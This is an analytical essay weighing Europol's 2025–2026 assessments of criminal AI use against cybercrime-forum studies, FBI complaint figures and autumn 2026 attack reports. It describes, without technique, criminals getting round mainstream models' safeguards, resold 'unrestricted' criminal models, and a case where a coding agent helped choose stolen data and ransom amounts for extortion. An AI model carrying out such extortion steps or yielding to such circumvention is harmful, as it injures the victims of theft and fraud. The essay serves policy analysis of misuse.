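Europol does not say in the EU-SOCTA 2025, the IOCTA 2026 or the June 2026 networks report how many crimes involve AI. The subtitle of the IOCTA 2026 names AI, encryption and proxies as expanding cybercrime, but the section on automation and AI is only three paragraphs long. That section describes no cases and cites only Unit 42's article about criminal language models. Unit 42 is part of a security company, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

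### Criticism of the method

In the commentary at the end of the EU-SOCTA 2025, Europol's academic advisers asked for more peer-reviewed research and clearer definitions. Definitions are important for AI because a fraudster who corrects an email with a chatbot and one who imitates a chief executive on a live video call are both using it, but the first could easily have managed without it. Europol often groups AI with "other new technologies", which makes AI's role in a crime even harder to judge.

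Criminologists criticised EU threat assessments long before the assessments covered AI. In 2009 Petrus van Duyne and Tom Vander Beken argued that EU policy on organised crime rested on a vague concept and weak evidence. A year later, Zoutendijk reviewed several organised crime threat assessments and questioned whether their methods were valid and reliable. Europol has since changed its method and now publishes its indicators, but outsiders still cannot see the police data behind a particular statement.

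Police data is still worth using because investigators see things that surveys and public sources miss. Europol describes "closed" ransomware groups whose members have probably worked together for years. They write their own malware, talk on private channels and buy few services from other criminals, so they leave fewer traces in leaked or seized data. Researchers who read public forums are unlikely to find them. Victims can also provide only limited evidence, because they often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

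Statistics also arrive late. The FBI first published separate figures on AI-related complaints in 2026, three years after Europol's report on ChatGPT. Police forces that waited for such figures would have had no warning until then. But the delay only justifies publishing forecasts early. When Europol writes that criminals already use AI in some way, it could reasonably give a case or a number.

### What criminals write on forums

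Hughes and colleagues tested whether AI helps unskilled people commit cybercrime. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

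Researchers who studied cybercrime forums found little sign that AI had lowered the skill needed for hacking. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, while beginners could not spot and correct a model's mistakes. Beginners also had less need for AI because the forums already offered ready-made attack scripts, some of them free. In the first half of 2026, many forum members started using Anthropic's model Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, but newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. For cyber-attacks, this is evidence against Europol's description of AI as a catalyst that lets people commit crimes beyond their skills.

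The study also casts doubt on the importance of criminal language models. Europol is right that they exist, and sellers advertised them on most of the major forums until late 2024. But most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about what the models might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. People who claimed to have developed one well-known product wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers also cite an earlier study, which found that 212 such services ran on only eight underlying systems.

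Many forum members tried to get round the safeguards of mainstream models. After late 2024 they found this increasingly difficult, and a method usually worked for a week at most. This supports Europol's remark that relying on public models is a weakness for criminals.

The researchers and Europol are closer on fraud. Forum members used AI for romance scams, fake social media accounts and websites full of generated text that earn advertising money. These schemes make little profit per victim or page, so they depend on volume, as Europol's claim about efficiency would predict. One member said that, after spending money on a computer and software, they answered people in real time with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, appeared on video calls with a deepfake. This is only one person's account, but it shows that the live impersonation Europol describes is plausible outside large organisations.

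Europol reports that criminals use deepfakes in CEO fraud, but Hughes and colleagues found mostly speculation and news stories about deepfake fraud against companies. They think more professional groups may be doing this out of sight. The forums do support another part of the IOCTA 2026. In 2026, members talked more about phone farms and about residential proxies, which route internet traffic through ordinary homes so that it looks legitimate. Europol emphasises similar infrastructure in its account of online fraud.

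A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), examined the stages of fraud that criminals connect with AI. It used 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. Of these, 1,102 (0.3%) contained at least one of 32 AI-related expressions. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards.

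The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. The community about defrauding banks had three, and the one about money laundering had five. Both communities are small, but mentions of AI were also at least 20 times rarer there as a share of all posts and comments. The five mentions in eight years of discussion give little support to Europol's statement that "AI-driven automation" helps criminals hide transactions.

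Sundriyal and colleagues treat mentions of AI as a sign of adoption, which is a rough measure. A post that mocks AI counts as much as one by a satisfied user, and a fraudster may use a chatbot every day without writing about it.

Both studies cover forums that anyone can join, and Hughes and colleagues say they did not set out to study serious organised crime, so the groups that matter most to Europol may be missing. The researchers argue that if AI had brought criminals large gains, someone would probably be selling the tools or sharing guides on the forums, as happened with earlier inventions. This argument is reasonable for methods that are easy to copy, but weaker for a group that earns more by keeping its method secret.

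### What victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints in 2025 that contained AI-related information, with losses of $893 million. The marketing news site PPC Land puts the totals for all complaints at 1,008,597 and $20.877 billion. Complaints containing AI-related information therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

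| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance fraud and similar scams | $929 million | Over $19 million | 2% |

Investment fraud makes up about 70% of all AI-related losses, based on the figure in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. This fits the attention Europol gives it. Europol's view that AI has made business email compromise easier and more realistic is harder to reconcile with the data, since AI-related cases account for only about 1% of losses from that fraud.

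Between 2023 and 2025, as language models became widely used, losses from investment fraud reported to the FBI rose by 89%, but those from business email compromise rose by only 3%. Companies may have improved their defences in the same period, so the small rise in those losses does not prove that AI has no effect. Phishing complaints fell by more than a third, while losses from phishing rose more than elevenfold, to $216 million. This is consistent with criminals sending fewer but more convincing messages. However, the FBI does not attribute the change to AI, and people may have become less likely to report messages that cost them nothing.

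The AI figures could be wrong in either direction. iTnews reports that the FBI said they might be too low. A victim who never suspected AI would not mention it. The figures could also be too high, because "AI-related information" is a broad category that could include a fake investment in an AI company, even if the fraudsters did not use AI. The figures also come mainly from people in the United States, and Europol has published nothing comparable for the EU.

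### AI agents

In the EU-SOCTA 2025, Europol wrote that autonomous AI "could" lead to AI-controlled criminal networks. A year later, in the IOCTA 2026, it described agentic AI both as a "developing driver" and as something cybercriminals had already begun to use. It also expected agentic AI to raise the threat from online fraud "to unprecedented levels" by automating parts of the criminal process.

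The statement about existing use is ambiguous. Europol writes that criminals have begun using systems "capable of autonomously conducting entire criminal workflows", but a criminal could use such a system for a single step and do the rest by hand. The sentence also follows an introduction to examples of what the future of cybercrime might look like. The two passages can both be true if some cybercriminals are experimenting with agents while fraud networks mostly are not, but Europol does not explain this.

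At least one criminal case is well documented. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. Months earlier, Europol had predicted in the EU-SOCTA that attackers would use AI to sort stolen information. The agent did much of the work in this extortion campaign, although a person still directed it.

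Anthropic also reported that a group involved in espionage had used its tools. According to Hughes and colleagues, the group used AI to run widely available hacking programs on a larger scale, and a rebuttal of the report pointed to a high failure rate. Reports like these are useful because an AI company can see what users ask its models to do. But outsiders usually cannot check the records, and each company sees only the misuse of its own products. Europol cites neither case in its passages on agentic AI.

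The forum study gives an idea of how common such methods were. Hughes and colleagues considered a scenario close to Europol's AI-controlled networks, in which one person buys a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and lets it run. Up to December 2025, they found almost no discussion of using agents to manage hacked computers, set up servers or cash out stolen money. Some discussion of agents appeared in the first half of 2026, mostly about using them for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. So "developing driver" was the better description of what most cybercriminals were doing up to the middle of 2026.

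### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, had forecast that most threat groups without the most advanced capabilities would use or adapt commercial and open-source AI models in the period to 2027. Earlier in 2026, the agency had not yet seen a rise in the most serious attacks, and The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that nationally significant incidents had been fairly steady since the previous October. The agency traced most of these incidents to foreign governments rather than criminals.

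On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Hughes and colleagues had already seen an active trade in such accounts on the forums. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

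Other countries reported something similar. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count includes breaches whether or not AI was involved. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

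These reports support Europol's claims about speed, scale and efficiency. They also show that the forum studies, whose data end in January and July 2026, are already out of date on how often attackers use agents. The reports provide less evidence about skill. If attacks require fewer resources, people who could not carry them out before may start doing so, but experienced attackers may also attack more often, and the NCSC's description is consistent with both possibilities.

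The reports also do not show how much of the increase comes from organised crime. Europol writes that states use cybercriminals as proxies and buy services on the same criminal markets as other buyers. An attack on a power company could therefore come from a criminal group, a government or a group working for a government.

### Europol's requests for powers and money

Europol bases several recommendations in the IOCTA 2026 on the "velocity gap" between criminals and police. It argues that police forces must invest in their own AI and work more closely with private companies. It wants internet companies to keep the same kinds of data for the same length of time, because the data are often gone by the time investigators ask for them. It also calls for stronger rules on lawful access to data and for measures against the criminal use of encrypted messaging.

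Europol has an interest in how governments respond to its assessments. The Commission wants to double Europol's staff, in addition to the extra funding in its June 2026 proposal. This interest shows in the forewords to the EU-SOCTA 2025. In the first, Europol's director writes of taking the agency to a "new level of ambition" that the Commission had set out in 2024. In the second, Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, promises to strengthen Europol and give police better access to data.

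Critics can reasonably object that Europol stands to gain if the threat is serious, and that it assesses the threat with data nobody else can check. They can also object that Europol's requests do not follow from its evidence on AI. The problems it describes include encrypted groups that exchange child abuse material, web hosts that ignore court requests, and slow legal cooperation between countries, all of which would exist without AI.

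The requests also have drawbacks. Many cryptographers and digital rights groups argue that any way for police to read encrypted messages would create a weakness that criminals and hostile states could also exploit. Data retention affects everyone who uses a phone or the internet. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the data retention directive because it interfered too much with privacy.

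Hughes and colleagues sum up their advice as "don't panic". They recommend that AI companies keep strengthening the safeguards in their models, since even imperfect safeguards make crime slower and more expensive. They also want regulation of platforms that offer harmful tools to the public. Most of these measures would not require new police powers.

Europol can reply that having an interest does not make it wrong. Investigators are the first to notice when they cannot get evidence, and Europol openly calls the IOCTA a law enforcement view. It says police should adopt AI while respecting fundamental rights and data protection. Many of its cases also depend on cooperation between countries, as the Danish-led investigation did.

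Europol gives no figures for the velocity gap, such as how long a fraud takes or how long police wait for data. The FBI's report offers some indirect evidence that speed matters. Criminals who take over a bank account may make 50 or more transfers to accounts at different banks at the same time. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money acted in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. The team relied on fast cooperation with banks and did not read encrypted messages.

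The autumn attacks strengthen the case for more staff and faster tools, since police now face more attacks and attackers need fewer resources to carry them out. They support the case on encryption much less, because the NCSC mainly recommended ordinary security practices.
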